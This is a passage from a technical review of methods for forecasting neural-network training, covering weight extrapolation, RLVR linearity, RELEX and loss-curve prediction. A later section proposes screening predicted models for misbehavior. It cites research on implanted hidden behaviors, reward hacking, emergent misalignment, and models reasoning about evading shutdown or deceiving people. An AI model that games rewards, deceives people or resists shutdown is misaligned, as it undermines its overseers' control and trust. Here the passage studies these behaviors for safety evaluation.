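Normal training corrects small errors because the optimizer computes a new gradient at every step, but a five-epoch jump skips those corrections. Small errors in DMD's eigenvalues therefore compound over the jump, and errors in different weights can reinforce each other. The network may land where the gradients are very large, which makes the next optimizer step very large too. After a few such steps, the weights can become too large for the computer to represent.

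When Wang and colleagues replaced PDT's two tests with a random selection that accepted the same share of predictions, training often ended in unrecoverable numerical errors. Limiting the number of jumps is therefore not enough, because a random selection includes predictions of the wrong size or direction, and a minority of very bad ones can ruin a run.

An experiment with AlexNet separated the effects of the two tests. Each version of the method had 20 runs, one for each combination of two learning rates, two jump lengths (three and five epochs), and five random seeds. All 20 runs finished with both tests, 16 with only the size test, and one with only the direction test. That one run had an accuracy of 10%, no better than guessing among ten categories. Evidently, a prediction in the right direction can still ruin a run if nothing limits its size. Direction matters too, particularly over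 long jumps. With five-epoch jumps, the higher learning rate, and only the size test, two of five runs finished, both with an accuracy of 10%.

The researchers also tried using the validation loss as a warning sign. They accepted all predictions while it was falling and planned to return to normal training as soon as it rose. The predictions gave a slight advantage at first, but the warning came too late. The loss surged, and the network did not recover even after they switched back to normal training.

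### The falling share of accepted predictions

PDT accepts fewer predictions as training goes on. In AlexNet with a learning rate of 0.05, it accepted 16.9% of predictions in epochs 5 to 20, 8.5% in epochs 21 to 40, and 0.7% in epochs 41 to 60. In ResNet-50 and the vision transformers on ImageNet, the share fell much more sharply near the start. Wang and colleagues suggest that large networks have a short initial period in which the loss falls steeply and the weights move consistently, before their complicated dynamics dominate.

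If this is right, the first epochs of a large run would be the easiest to extrapolate but the least representative of later training. A forecaster who tested a method on checkpoints from those epochs would overestimate how well it works on the rest of the run.

However, the share of accepted predictions is an imperfect measure of how predictable the weights are. PDT checks each prediction against the weight's latest change, not its later value, so it can accept wrong predictions and reject correct ones. The permitted range also narrows at lower learning rates, because the optimizer takes smaller steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, PDT accepted only about 0.1% of its predictions for AlexNet's weights at any stage.

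In AlexNet, about half of all predictions failed the direction test throughout training, roughly as many as would fail if DMD chose directions at random. The share that failed for being too large rose from about 20% to about 50%, which accounts for the fall in accepted predictions. The learning rate was decreasing over the same period, so DMD was extrapolating from epochs with larger steps than the current one. A forecaster who knew the schedule might be able to correct some of the error in size, but the direction failures would remain.

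### Predictors trained on other networks

PDT uses five of a network's own checkpoints to learn how its weights change. Another approach is to train a second network on the recorded weight trajectories of many earlier runs, then use it to predict the weights of a new run. Sinha and colleagues introduced this idea in 2017 with Introspection, and Jang and colleagues developed it into Weight Nowcaster Networks (WNNs) in 2023. "Nowcasting" here means predicting the near future, not detecting a change as it happens.

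*Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks* (Knyazev, Moudgil et al., 2024) describes Introspection and WNNs and introduces a third method, NiNo. Introspection and WNNs use a small network to predict a weight's future value from that weight's past values alone. WNNs also rescale each weight's history so that the same predictor can handle large and small weights. By default, they use five epochs of history and predict five epochs ahead. Introspection doesn't rescale the history and has no simple rule for when to jump to the predicted weights.

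NiNo also accounts for how the weights are connected by representing the network as a graph, in which the nodes are neurons and the edges carry the past values of the weights between them. A graph neural network, which passes information between neighboring nodes, then predicts the future value of every weight. The graph has to reflect which neurons can be swapped without changing the network's output. This is difficult for transformers, because neurons can be swapped within an attention head but not between heads. When Knyazev and colleagues used a simpler graph that ignored this restriction, the reduction in training steps on one language task fell from 48.9% to 12.8%.

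Language models often see their training data only once, so NiNo schedules its predictions by training steps rather than epochs. It uses five checkpoints 200 steps apart and makes one jump every 1,000 steps. It can predict weights at several distances ahead, and Knyazev and colleagues shorten the jumps as training proceeds. Without this shortening, the average reduction in training steps fell from 48.9% to 40.8%, which suggests that here too the distance over which predictions are useful shrinks during training.

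Knyazev and colleagues trained NiNo on about 1.6 million checkpoints from 1,000 small networks, the largest with 1.6 million weights, and tested it on nine tasks, five of which used a dataset or network it had not been trained on. On average, NiNo needed 48.9% fewer steps than Adam to reach a target performance, and WNNs needed 26.5% fewer. A simple method that extends a straight line through the last five values of each weight needed 27.3% fewer, although it requires no training on earlier runs. They note that WNNs may therefore have learned only a very simple rule. When they added NiNo's scaling and shrinking jumps to WNNs, the reduction rose to 39.8%. Much of NiNo's advantage over the original WNNs therefore comes from these two changes and not from the graph.

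NiNo transferred to larger networks with mixed results. It saved about 40% of training steps on a language model with 7 million weights but only about 15% on one with 29 million. It saved about 30% on a model with 111 million weights, whose architecture was not in NiNo's training data. All of these models are tiny compared with current language models. The experiments also used constant learning rates, which removes one of the main reasons the weights' trajectory changes direction. The results show that some regularities in how weights change carry over between networks, since a predictor trained only on small networks could be useful on one about 70 times larger.

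Correlation Mode Decomposition, which Brokman and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no earlier training runs. It groups weights that move together during training and describes each weight in a group as a scaled and shifted copy of one reference weight, which greatly compresses the trajectory. Forecasting the weights would still require predicting the reference weights' future values.

### Which weights are predictable

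The savings in training time are averages over whole networks, so they do not show which weights move predictably. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, the source of the limit √(1 − R²) in the previous section, examines this by comparing predictions with later checkpoints. Wang and colleagues found that biases (constants added to a neuron's input) and normalization weights (which rescale the values inside a network) were the easiest to predict, but these make up only 0.06% of the Pythia model with 70 million weights.

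The researchers checked whether each weight in the large matrices had moved in the same direction over the latest 1,000 steps as it did overall in the next 5,000. Random directions would agree half the time. In the 70-million-weight model, agreement soon fell below half and reached a low of about 43%, so a weight was somewhat more likely to reverse direction than to continue. At this time scale, extending the latest movement would have predicted a weight's direction less accurately than random guessing.

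The small, shifting groups of predictable weights within the matrices accounted for about 6% of the measurements. In the matrices that control attention, these groups were at first spread over nearly all layers, but in most of the Pythia models they later became confined to a few layers, usually deep in the network. In every type of layer examined, the five strongest shared patterns of movement accounted for two to four times as much of the variation as they would if the weights moved independently. This supports the premise of Correlation Mode Decomposition, but shared movement is not necessarily predictable.

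DMD also underestimated how far the matrices would move. In six Pythia models, Wang and colleagues recorded when the predicted movement first fell persistently below half of the actual movement. This happened at step 58,000 in the smallest model, which has 14 million weights, and earlier in each larger one, down to step 11,000 in the model with 1.4 billion. By the last checkpoint measured, the typical prediction was 13% to 38% of the actual movement. A forecaster relying on these fits would have thought the weights were settling down when they were still moving considerably. The Pythia models were trained on the same data with the same batch size, unlike the networks compared in the PDT experiments, so they provide better evidence that size itself matters.

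A model whose weights move more predictably can still end up less accurate. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each training step, adds a steady drift that is easy to extrapolate. In a small vision transformer, each increase in weight decay made the weights' movement more predictable, but accuracy was about 71% at the strongest setting, compared with 76% at the next strongest.

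Wang and colleagues used these findings to choose which weights should jump when training two small vision transformers. They filtered predictions for size and direction, much as in PDT. When every weight was eligible, the filter accepted about 24% of predictions, and accuracy rose by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points over normal training. Accuracy rose by about 0.9 points when only biases, normalization weights and similar small parameters were eligible, even though the filter then accepted less than 1%. They ran only three seeds per network and did not measure time saved, but the results suggest that most of the accepted predictions for the large matrices helped little or did harm.

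### Lowering the loss without following the path

A jump can be useful even if it doesn't land where normal training would have gone, because it only has to lower the loss. Dogra and Redman show this in a network with four inputs and two outputs. To solve its task, the network needed some weights to rise above 1 and others to fall below 0.5, and any further change made no difference. The most successful operators treated each weight separately and predicted exponential growth or decay. They greatly overshot the path of normal training, which helped because the weights crossed the two thresholds sooner.

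An example in the PDT paper raises a similar doubt. Wang and colleagues minimized a function of six variables. Gradient descent took 53 steps and PDT took 27, but gradient descent with the learning rate tripled for three of the variables took 25, without any prediction. The paper also proves that, with full-batch gradient descent and a small enough learning rate, a PDT jump cannot raise the loss. The proof doesn't require accurate predictions. It uses only the fact that each accepted change has the right direction and a permitted size, so it would also apply to changes picked at random within those limits.

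DMD's predictions still help to identify weights that can safely move faster. When the researchers raised the learning rate of randomly chosen AlexNet weights to match the length of PDT's jumps, training improved less than with PDT and often became unstable. One could test whether DMD also predicts how far its selected weights will move by speeding up those weights by a fixed factor and seeing whether PDT still does better.

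An experiment with NiNo gives direct evidence that a successful jump can leave the original path. Knyazev and colleagues projected the weights from one image task onto two dimensions and compared the paths of several methods. NiNo made its jumps in a run that used Adam, but its path resembled that of AdamW at twice the speed. AdamW differs from Adam in how it applies weight decay, and the Adam run used no weight decay. NiNo had been trained partly on language models trained with AdamW, which may explain the resemblance.

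All these methods also return to normal training after each jump, so the optimizer can correct moderate errors and the next prediction starts from fresh checkpoints. A developer at step 5,000 who wants to predict what a model will be like at step 100,000 cannot rely on these corrections, and every error carries over into the next predicted step. A method that works well for short jumps may therefore be useless for such a long forecast.

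For forecasting behavior, the kind of model a jump produces matters more than the training time it saves. The PolyPythias runs showed that models with nearly the same score can answer many individual questions differently, so a jump that lowers the loss could still produce a model with different abilities than normal training would. Researchers could test this by continuing to train two copies of the same checkpoint, one with jumps and one without, and comparing their answers once they reach the same loss. Normal runs that differ only in their batches would also disagree on some questions, so the baseline should be the amount of disagreement between them.

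## Near-linear change in reinforcement learning of language models

Predictions of future weights were useful only over short stretches of supervised training, where a network learns to reproduce given answers. Longer forecasts look more feasible in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a language model's weights move in nearly straight lines for much of an RLVR run.

In RLVR, the model writes several answers to each question, often 8 or 16, and the checking program gives each correct answer a reward r of 1 and each incorrect one 0. A common algorithm, GRPO, then compares each answer with the others to the same question:

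A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

The optimizer makes every token of an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If two of eight answers are correct, A is 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each incorrect one. If all eight are correct, the rewards don't differ and the question contributes nothing to the update.

### How straight the paths are

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang and colleagues fitted straight lines to individual weights in twelve RLVR runs, with three algorithms and models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. They left out weights that never changed. The median R², the share of a weight's variance that the line accounts for, was between 0.73 and 0.87 in these runs, compared with 0.43 in a supervised run. The supervised result is about what chance would produce, since a random walk without drift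 has an average R² of about 0.44 against time.

The outputs changed almost as steadily. The researchers took solutions that the initial model wrote to problems from AIME24, a mathematics competition, and computed the log-probability of each token at every checkpoint. The median R² was between 0.73 and 0.84. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, while tokens inside calculations barely changed. However, this method can't show how the probability of a new kind of answer changes, because the initial model wrote all the solutions.

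Normalization weights, which were among the easiest to predict in supervised training, were an exception and did not follow straight lines here, perhaps because they settle early. Some tokens also changed a lot without a clear trend. The model's weights also stopped moving in straight lines near entropy collapse, when next-token probabilities become so concentrated that the model rarely samples alternatives.

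Wang and colleagues ruled out a small learning rate, the AdamW optimizer, and supervised training before RLVR as explanations for the linearity. They attribute it to noise in the reward. Every token in a correct answer gets the same credit, even in mistaken steps, so single updates are erratic. Over many updates the errors cancel, leaving a steady drift toward the kinds of answers that most often succeed. They also prove that the GRPO gradient stays close to a fixed direction as long as the weights remain near their starting point. Adding random noise to supervised training raised its median R² from 0.43 to 0.58, which supports their explanation but leaves much of the gap between supervised training and RLVR unexplained.

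### Extrapolating from two checkpoints

If the weights move in straight lines, two checkpoints are enough to predict a third. From checkpoints at steps t0 and t1, Wang and colleagues predict the weights at a later step t′:

W(t′) = W(t0) + β(W(t1) − W(t0)), with β = (t′ − t0)/(t1 − t0)

One test used checkpoints from steps 0 and 300. For a target of step 900, β is 3, so a weight that rose from 0.500 to 0.502 in the first 300 steps has a predicted value of 0.506. The predicted model's score on AIME24 rose for targets up to about step 900 and fell for later ones, partly because β also multiplies errors. If noise shifted the weight at step 300 by 0.0005, the prediction would be off by 0.0015 at step 900 and by 0.0025 at step 1,500.

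The best β depends on the task, and the researchers recommend tuning it on validation data. They also alternated short stretches of real training with extrapolation. With 20 real steps followed by 100 extrapolated ones, the model needed 180 real steps to score above 0.38 on AIME24, compared with 1,100 in normal training, which gives the headline speedup of 6.1 times. To reach 0.40, a schedule of 100 real and 100 extrapolated steps needed 900 real steps, a speedup of 1.6 times. As with the jumps in supervised training, the real steps correct earlier errors, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate a single long forecast would be.

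Wang and colleagues also applied the formula to logits, the numbers from which a model computes its token probabilities. The extrapolated model scored 0.446 on AIME24, compared with 0.419 for normal training, possibly because extrapolation continued the early improvement and avoided the damage that late training can do. This is useful for producing a better model, but it makes the forecast inaccurate, because the extrapolated model does not show the real model's deterioration.

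### RELEX

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, introduced RELEX, which uses every early checkpoint instead of two. It treats each weight tensor (one of the matrices or vectors that make up the model) separately:

1. Subtract the initial weights from each early checkpoint, and write each difference as one row of a matrix.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of this matrix and keep only its first direction, v, which accounts for more of the movement than any other.
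3. Calculate a coefficient c(t) for each checkpoint, which measures how far the tensor has moved along v.
4. Fit a line, c(t) = at + b.
5. Predict the weights at step T as W(0) + (aT + b)v.

This method is rank-1 because it keeps a single direction. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, the line fitted the coefficient with an R² above 0.98 for most tensors. Keeping 5 or 10 directions made the predictions slightly worse, which suggests that the additional directions contain mostly noise. When a cubic curve replaced the line, accuracy fell to 0.2% by step 300.

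Wei and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and compared their accuracy with that of RELEX's predictions. The last two columns show the results of extrapolating to step 1,000.

| Model | Before RLVR | After RLVR | RELEX, using 15–20% of the steps | Step 1,000, from 50 steps | Step 1,000, from 125 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 66.3% | 71.6% |
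| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 78.3% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% | 22.7% | 85.6% |

The main results are impressive, but the long forecasts depended heavily on how many training steps were observed. Observing more steps greatly improved the prediction for the largest model but made it much worse for the middle-sized one, whose predicted version was less accurate than the model before training. A forecaster would have to choose the number of steps without knowing whether more would help. Wei and colleagues suggest monitoring whether v drifts as new checkpoints arrive. The real runs stopped at step 500, so there are no trained models to compare with the predictions for step 1,000.

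RELEX builds on AlphaRL, a method from *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Cai and colleagues found that a single direction per weight matrix, suitably rescaled, recovered about 99% of the reasoning performance gained in reinforcement learning. This did not hold for supervised fine-tuning. AlphaRL computes the direction anew at each checkpoint, whereas RELEX computes one for the whole observed period. AlphaRL also relates the direction to accuracy instead of time, so it predicts the weights at a given accuracy, not at a given step. Cai and colleagues express accuracy relative to that of the fully trained model, which a forecaster would have to guess.

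AlphaRL used the first 40% of one run to produce a model that averaged 53.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 53.4 for the fully trained model. It fell about two points short with two other algorithms. Its predictions were much less accurate when it used only the first 10% of the steps. When Wei and colleagues gave AlphaRL and RELEX the same 15–20% of a run, RELEX scored higher on MATH for all three models.

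In *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) found the dominant direction less predictable. They fitted lines to the first ten checkpoints of RLVR runs and used them to predict the next five, which is a stricter test than fitting a line to a completed run. The predictions were poor for more than half of the parameter updates. For some, R² was below −0.5, so the average of the later values would have been more accurate. Chen and colleagues trained a nonlinear predictor instead and saved about 37.5% of the training compute, but Wei and colleagues found no consistent benefit from replacing their line with a neural network.

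### Similar scores from different weights

RELEX can match a trained model's score without matching its weights. Wei and colleagues predicted how the weights of the 1.5-billion-weight model would move, using its first 75 training steps, and compared the prediction with the real movement. At step 100, the cosine between the two directions was 0.72, and the predicted movement was 1.26 times as long as the real one. By step 500, the cosine had fallen to 0.35 and the ratio had risen to 2.70. If these averages described a single tensor, the predicted weights would be about 2.5 times as far from the real ones as the initial weights were. Predicting no change would have given a smaller error in weight space, though the resulting model would have scored 23 points lower on MATH.

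A possible explanation is that only a few directions matter much. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured how much more an update changes a model's next-token probabilities than a random update of the same size. RLVR moved the weights by only about a thousandth of their overall size, but its effect was roughly 400 to 1,500 times that of an equally large random change. A prediction could therefore be far off in most directions and still get the important ones right. For a model with one billion weights, the ratio of RLVR's effect to a random update's stayed between 480 and 620 from step 200 to step 2,600. How much the outputs change per unit of weight movement may thus be fairly predictable, but the ratio does not show which outputs change.

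Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, describes a way to find out. He applies a singular value decomposition to the updates between checkpoints, which gives a set of directions uₖ, called modes, and the distance aₖ(t) that the weights move along each one at step t. The change in the output f for a prompt x is then approximately

f(x, w(t+1)) − f(x, w(t)) ≈ Σₖ aₖ(t) J(x, w(t)) uₖ

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The product J uₖ is the effect of moving one unit along mode k. It can change during training even though the mode itself is fixed.

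To test whether learning depends on these modes, Honarvar retrained small transformers on a task that required induction and prevented the weights from moving along the mode with the largest effect on the output. This lowered accuracy on unseen examples at step 7,000 from 95.7% to 29.8%. Blocking modes with similar movement but less effect on the output lowered it only to between 86% and 89%.

Honarvar's analysis of a Pythia model with 70 million weights gives reasons for caution about RELEX, although it concerns pretraining and not RLVR. The five modes with the largest effect on the output reproduced the change in the logits with an R² of 0.73, while the five with the most weight movement reached only 0.13. RELEX chooses its direction by the amount of movement, so it could miss a behavior that depends on a smaller change. He also found that 20 modes reproduced the logits with an R² of 0.97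 but gave a different most likely token from the real model on all 128 test texts.

A forecaster could calculate J v for RELEX's direction v on prompts that tempt a model to misbehave, to see which answers the predicted movement makes more likely. Honarvar computed his modes from completed runs and left early prediction to future work.

### Testing a predicted model for unwanted behavior

Extrapolated weights form a working model, unlike a predicted loss or eigenvalue. A developer at step 75 of a 500-step run could build the predicted final model, give it the usual safety tests, and change the run if that model failed them. The developer would not need to know in advance which internal signal to monitor.

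The warning would be useful only if the predicted model misbehaved in the same way as the real one. No published study appears to have tested whether it would. The experiments with RELEX, AlphaRL and two-checkpoint extrapolation all measured performance on reasoning or coding benchmarks.

Some related work suggests that the approach could succeed. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares models before and after fine-tuning and isolates deliberately implanted behaviors by keeping only the dominant direction of the weight difference. A single direction can therefore carry unwanted behavior as well as reasoning skill. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, amplifies the differences between models to bring out behaviors too rare for ordinary tests to catch. Extrapolating too far ahead might also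 amplify rare behaviors, which would help to find rare problems but could cause false alarms.

The closest behavioral test is in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which extrapolates along the line between the weights of models trained on programming tasks with stricter and more lenient checking programs. As the weights moved further in one direction, fewer programs exceeded their time or memory limits and more gave wrong answers, while the share of solved problems stayed nearly constant. Training had not produced any models that far along the line, so the extrapolated models could not be compared with trained ones.

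Public checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think would be a good place to start. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave its checkpoints 76 tasks designed to elicit reasoning about topics such as evading shutdown or deceiving people. Before preference training and RLVR, 25% of answers contained such reasoning. The rate was 38% at RLVR step 50 and 46% at step 200, but 12% at the end. A line through the rates at steps 50 and 200 would predict an impossible 108% at step 1,375, where the measured rate was 17%. Extrapolating the weights might still predict the rate correctly, because behavior can rise and fall while the weights change linearly.

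The height of the peak is uncertain. With so few tasks, the 95% interval at step 200 runs from 34% to 58%, and two AI judges agreed on only 55% of the answers at that step. A researcher would need roughly 800 independent answers from each model to reliably distinguish a rate of 12% from one of 17%.

For a convincing comparison, researchers would choose the observed steps and the target step in advance, give the predicted and real models the same prompts, and compare individual answers as well as overall rates. The predicted model would have to match the real one better than the last observed checkpoint does, since that checkpoint already shows any misbehavior that has begun. As in the test of jumps suggested above, a second real run would provide a baseline by showing how closely two real runs agree.

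The comparison also needs negative runs, in which misalignment does not emerge. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a suitable setting, where some models learn to reward hack, or earn the reward without doing the task as intended. Broader misalignment, a form of emergent misalignment, increased when reward hacking began but not in runs without reward hacking. To decide which runs count as positive, researchers could adapt a criterion from *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which predicts misalignment from training data. Under that criterion, misalignment has emerged only if the increase is statistically significant and larger than the drift caused by harmless fine-tuning.

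### What could bend the line

Extrapolation may also fail for reward hacking, because a model can discover a new strategy by chance. Suppose each training step uses 128 questions with 16 answers each, or 2,048 answers. A trick the model tries once in 100,000 answers will appear about every 49 steps, but one it tries once in ten million will appear about every 4,900. Until the trick appears, no reward favors it, and early checkpoints may contain no sign of it. Once it succeeds on a question where the other answers fail, GRPO makes it more likely, and the weights may start to move in a new direction. The proof by Wang and colleagues doesn't cover this change if it takes the weights far from their starting point.

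Changing the reward or the questions during training can also change the direction in which the weights move. A developer might correct a faulty checking program halfway through, or introduce harder problems as the model improves. When harder problems are introduced in stages, Wang and colleagues expect the weights to follow a series of straight segments, one for each stage. A forecast from the first stage's checkpoints would then predict what the model would have become without the change, so the developer would need to make a new forecast using checkpoints from the new stage.

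Even without such a change, a long run may not stay near-linear, because the model's progress changes what it learns from. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows a 7-billion-parameter model through 20 passes over the MATH training set. Problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64% of the training weight. Accuracy on the training problems kept improving after accuracy on new ones had largely leveled off. An extrapolation from the first few passes would use data from when the model was still learning mostly from problems it often failed.

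Entropy collapse is another risk in long runs. Wang and colleagues do not know whether it causes the weights to deviate from their linear trend or happens after they deviate. If the deviation comes first, a growing error in short-range predictions could warn of the collapse, even though extrapolating the original line would not have predicted it.

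## Predicting loss, benchmark scores and the order in which skills appear

A forecaster can predict a model's final loss by extrapolating the loss from earlier in training. This is easier than predicting all of the model's weights, because the loss is a single number at each step.

### Fitting a curve to the first part of a run

A learning curve shows how a model's loss or accuracy changes during training. To extrapolate it, a forecaster chooses a family of curves, finds the one that best fits the measurements so far, and reads off its value at a later step. For a language model's loss, the usual family is the power law L = L₀ + A t^(−α), in which the loss falls ever more slowly toward a floor L₀ as the training step t increases.

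Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, fitted an extended power law to 20,000-step runs of a language model:

L = 2.628 + 0.429 S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411 S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far. S₂ accounts for the extra fall in the loss when the learning rate decreases. Each decrease adds its own size to S₂ immediately, 0.999 times that amount at the next step, 0.999² times that amount at the step after, and so on, up to a total of about 1,000 times the original decrease.

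Suppose a run holds the learning rate at 0.0002. After 10,000 steps, S₁ is 2, S₂ is 0, and the loss is 2.921. After 16,000 steps, the loss is 2.854. Extending this curve gives a forecast of 2.828 at step 20,000. But if the schedule lowers the learning rate steadily to zero over the last 4,000 steps, S₁ ends at 3.6 and S₂ at about 0.15, which gives a loss of 2.778. The forecast is only 0.05 too high, but at a constant learning rate the model would have needed about 34,000 steps to reach the same loss.

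More data from the first 16,000 steps would not correct this error, because S₂ is zero throughout those steps and any coefficient for it fits equally well. The forecaster has to estimate the coefficient from another run in which the learning rate fell. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) points out that the same effect makes scaling laws fitted to intermediate checkpoints unreliable.

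Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, found that two short runs, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule, were enough to predict the loss of runs three times as long. In the formula by Tissue and colleagues, the extra drop in loss after a sudden cut in the learning rate levels off exponentially. Luo and colleagues observed that the drop levels off more slowly, so they replaced the exponential with a power law. On unseen schedules, this reduced the average error for a model with 400 million weights from 0.0071 to 0.0053. For comparison, changing the random seed alone shifts the loss by about 0.001. *Puro-2B* (2026) adapts Luo and colleagues' formula, while *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) includes a term like Tissue and colleagues' S₂.

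An older approach uses Bayesian methods to produce a range of forecasts. These methods start from a prior, a probability distribution over possible learning curves, and give more weight to the curves that fit the observed steps. Doing this by random sampling is slow. In *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023) instead took artificial curves drawn from the prior, cut each off at a random point, and trained a transformer called LC-PFN to predict the distribution of the values after the cutoff. LC-PFN forecasts new curves more accurately than sampling does, and over 10,000 times faster.

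LC-PFN's forecasts are limited by its prior, which mixes three families of smooth curves and excludes any curve that ends lower than it starts. This prior gives very low probability to a long plateau followed by a sudden late jump, as in grokking. A narrow forecast interval from such a method therefore doesn't rule out a jump.

### One loss curve for models of different sizes

A developer who has already trained a small model can use its learning curve to forecast that of a larger one. The two curves differ in length and height, but rescaling can remove both differences. If T is the total number of steps and x the fraction completed, the rescaled loss is

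ℓ(x) = L(xT) / L(T)

*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) first reported that, after rescaling, the loss curves of well-tuned models of different sizes are nearly the same, an effect called collapse. When the learning rate decayed during training, the rescaled curves of different models were closer together than the curves of one model trained with different seeds.

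In *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues confirmed the effect in language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion weights. The curves collapse only if the models share a learning-rate schedule, a ratio of training tokens to weights, and an AdamW timescale. The timescale is roughly the fraction of the run over which the optimizer averages its updates, and it equals 1 divided by the product of the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of steps. Meta's Llama 2 models differ in both the token ratio and the timescale, and their curves don't collapse.

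The final loss L(T) is unknown during a run, so Bergsma and colleagues estimate it by choosing the value that best aligns the large model's partial curve with the small model's curve. For example, if the small model's loss at 30% of training was 1.15 times its final loss and the large model's loss at 30% is 2.53, the large model's predicted final loss is 2.53 / 1.15 = 2.20.

They used such forecasts to choose the weight decay for two large models. Stopping the trial runs after 30% of training was enough to find a nearly optimal setting for a model with 1.7 billion weights, and 10% was enough for one with 3.3 billion. Choosing the run with the lowest current loss failed for the smaller model.

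Comparing a run with the common curve can also reveal a fault. In one run of a model with 1.8 billion weights, the smoothed training loss rose visibly only after 90% of training. Comparing it with a model of 500 million weights showed that the run had left the common curve at about 60%, when the job restarted on a different hardware allocation. This led the developers to a numerical error that occurred only with certain batch sizes. After they fixed it and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, the loss followed the common curve closely.

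This is one faulty run, and Bergsma and colleagues did not measure a false-alarm rate. Their other runs suggest that an alarm for numerical faults would give false alarms unless it could distinguish faults from other causes of departure from the common curve. Some models left the curve early because their learning rates warmed up over different fractions of training. Some larger models left it late because their loss on the training data fell more than expected, while their loss on held-out data stayed on course.

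### Asking a language model to forecast a run

Researchers who judge whether a run is worth continuing also consider its settings and code. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do the same, using a benchmark of 682 real training runs. For each run, the language model receives the first 20% of the curve, the settings, a description of the experiment and parts of the code, and predicts eight later points with a range for each.

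The researchers compared 11 language models with eight other forecasting methods, including LC-PFN. They scored each method against persistence, a baseline that repeats the last observed value. A skill score of 0 means no improvement on persistence and 1 means a perfect forecast, so at 0.70 the typical error is 30% as large as with persistence.

On pretraining loss, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a skill of 0.70 and LC-PFN 0.66, so knowing about the experiment improved forecasts little beyond what the curve alone allowed. The gap was much larger on noisy reinforcement learning rewards, where Claude Opus 5 reached 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method 0.13. All methods did worse on runs uploaded by members of the public, which often had few recorded points, with Claude Opus 5 falling to 0.31 and LC-PFN to 0.07.

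The description matters most when something will change after the observed period. Zhao and colleagues trained small models in which a code change froze some of the weights after the first 20% of the run. Given a description of the change, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Choosing the run with the lower current loss was right in 46% of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the final loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116. Adding the complete curves of three related runs reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves by 39%.

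None of the methods gave reliable warning of failure. In a test with 100 failed runs and 200 similar healthy ones, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time when the failure was 2% of the training budget away. When it was 10% away, the language models did so 61% to 67% of the time. Excluding a monitor that tracked the quantity Zhao and colleagues had used to label many of the failures, the best monitor caught 41% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 20%. Bergsma and colleagues had a healthy reference curve to compare with their faulty run, which may be why the fault was visible much earlier.

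### Predicting accuracy from a checkpoint's weights

A checkpoint contains information beyond its loss and accuracy, some of which may help predict later accuracy. Städeli, Meynent and colleagues (2026), in *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, tested this on nine collections of image classifiers. Their method repeatedly ranks a group of partly trained models by predicted accuracy and stops training the lowest-ranked ones. The predictions, which they call "nowcasts", are of either the accuracy five epochs later or the final accuracy.

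A network's accuracy partway through training can be a poor guide to its final accuracy. In one collection of 192 networks trained for 100 epochs, the correlation between current and final rankings (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.81 at epoch 10 to 0.55 at epoch 50, and rose again only toward the end of training. A developer using current accuracy to decide which runs to stop would therefore have chosen worse at epoch 50 than at epoch 10.

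The table shows average results for the three collections in which models differed most. The middle column gives the difference in final accuracy between the best model in the original group and the best one that survived. The last column gives the share of the truly best models among the survivors.

| Information used for ranking | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Best models kept |
|---|---|---|
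| Current accuracy | 6.4 | 11% |
| History of accuracy and loss | 0.5 | 20% |
| Weight statistics | 0.2 | 67% |
| History and weight statistics | 0.2 | 72% |

The weight statistics are simple quantities such as the mean, variance and range. The learning curve alone accounts for most of the reduction in lost accuracy, but using the weights identifies many more of the best models. However, some of the networks differed mainly in width, and Städeli and colleagues acknowledge that the statistics may only reveal the width. A predictor given each network's settings might have done as well without the weights. In the six more uniform collections, choosing by current accuracy lost only about half a percentage point, so a better method could gain little.

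The predictor also learned from completed runs in the same collection as the runs it ranked. Developers who tune many similar small networks have such runs, but a developer training a single large language model does not.

### Why a score can jump while the loss falls smoothly

The way a benchmark scores answers can make gradual progress look abrupt. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the benchmark gives credit only if all ten are correct. If the errors are independent, the probability of credit is p¹⁰.

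| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Probability of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
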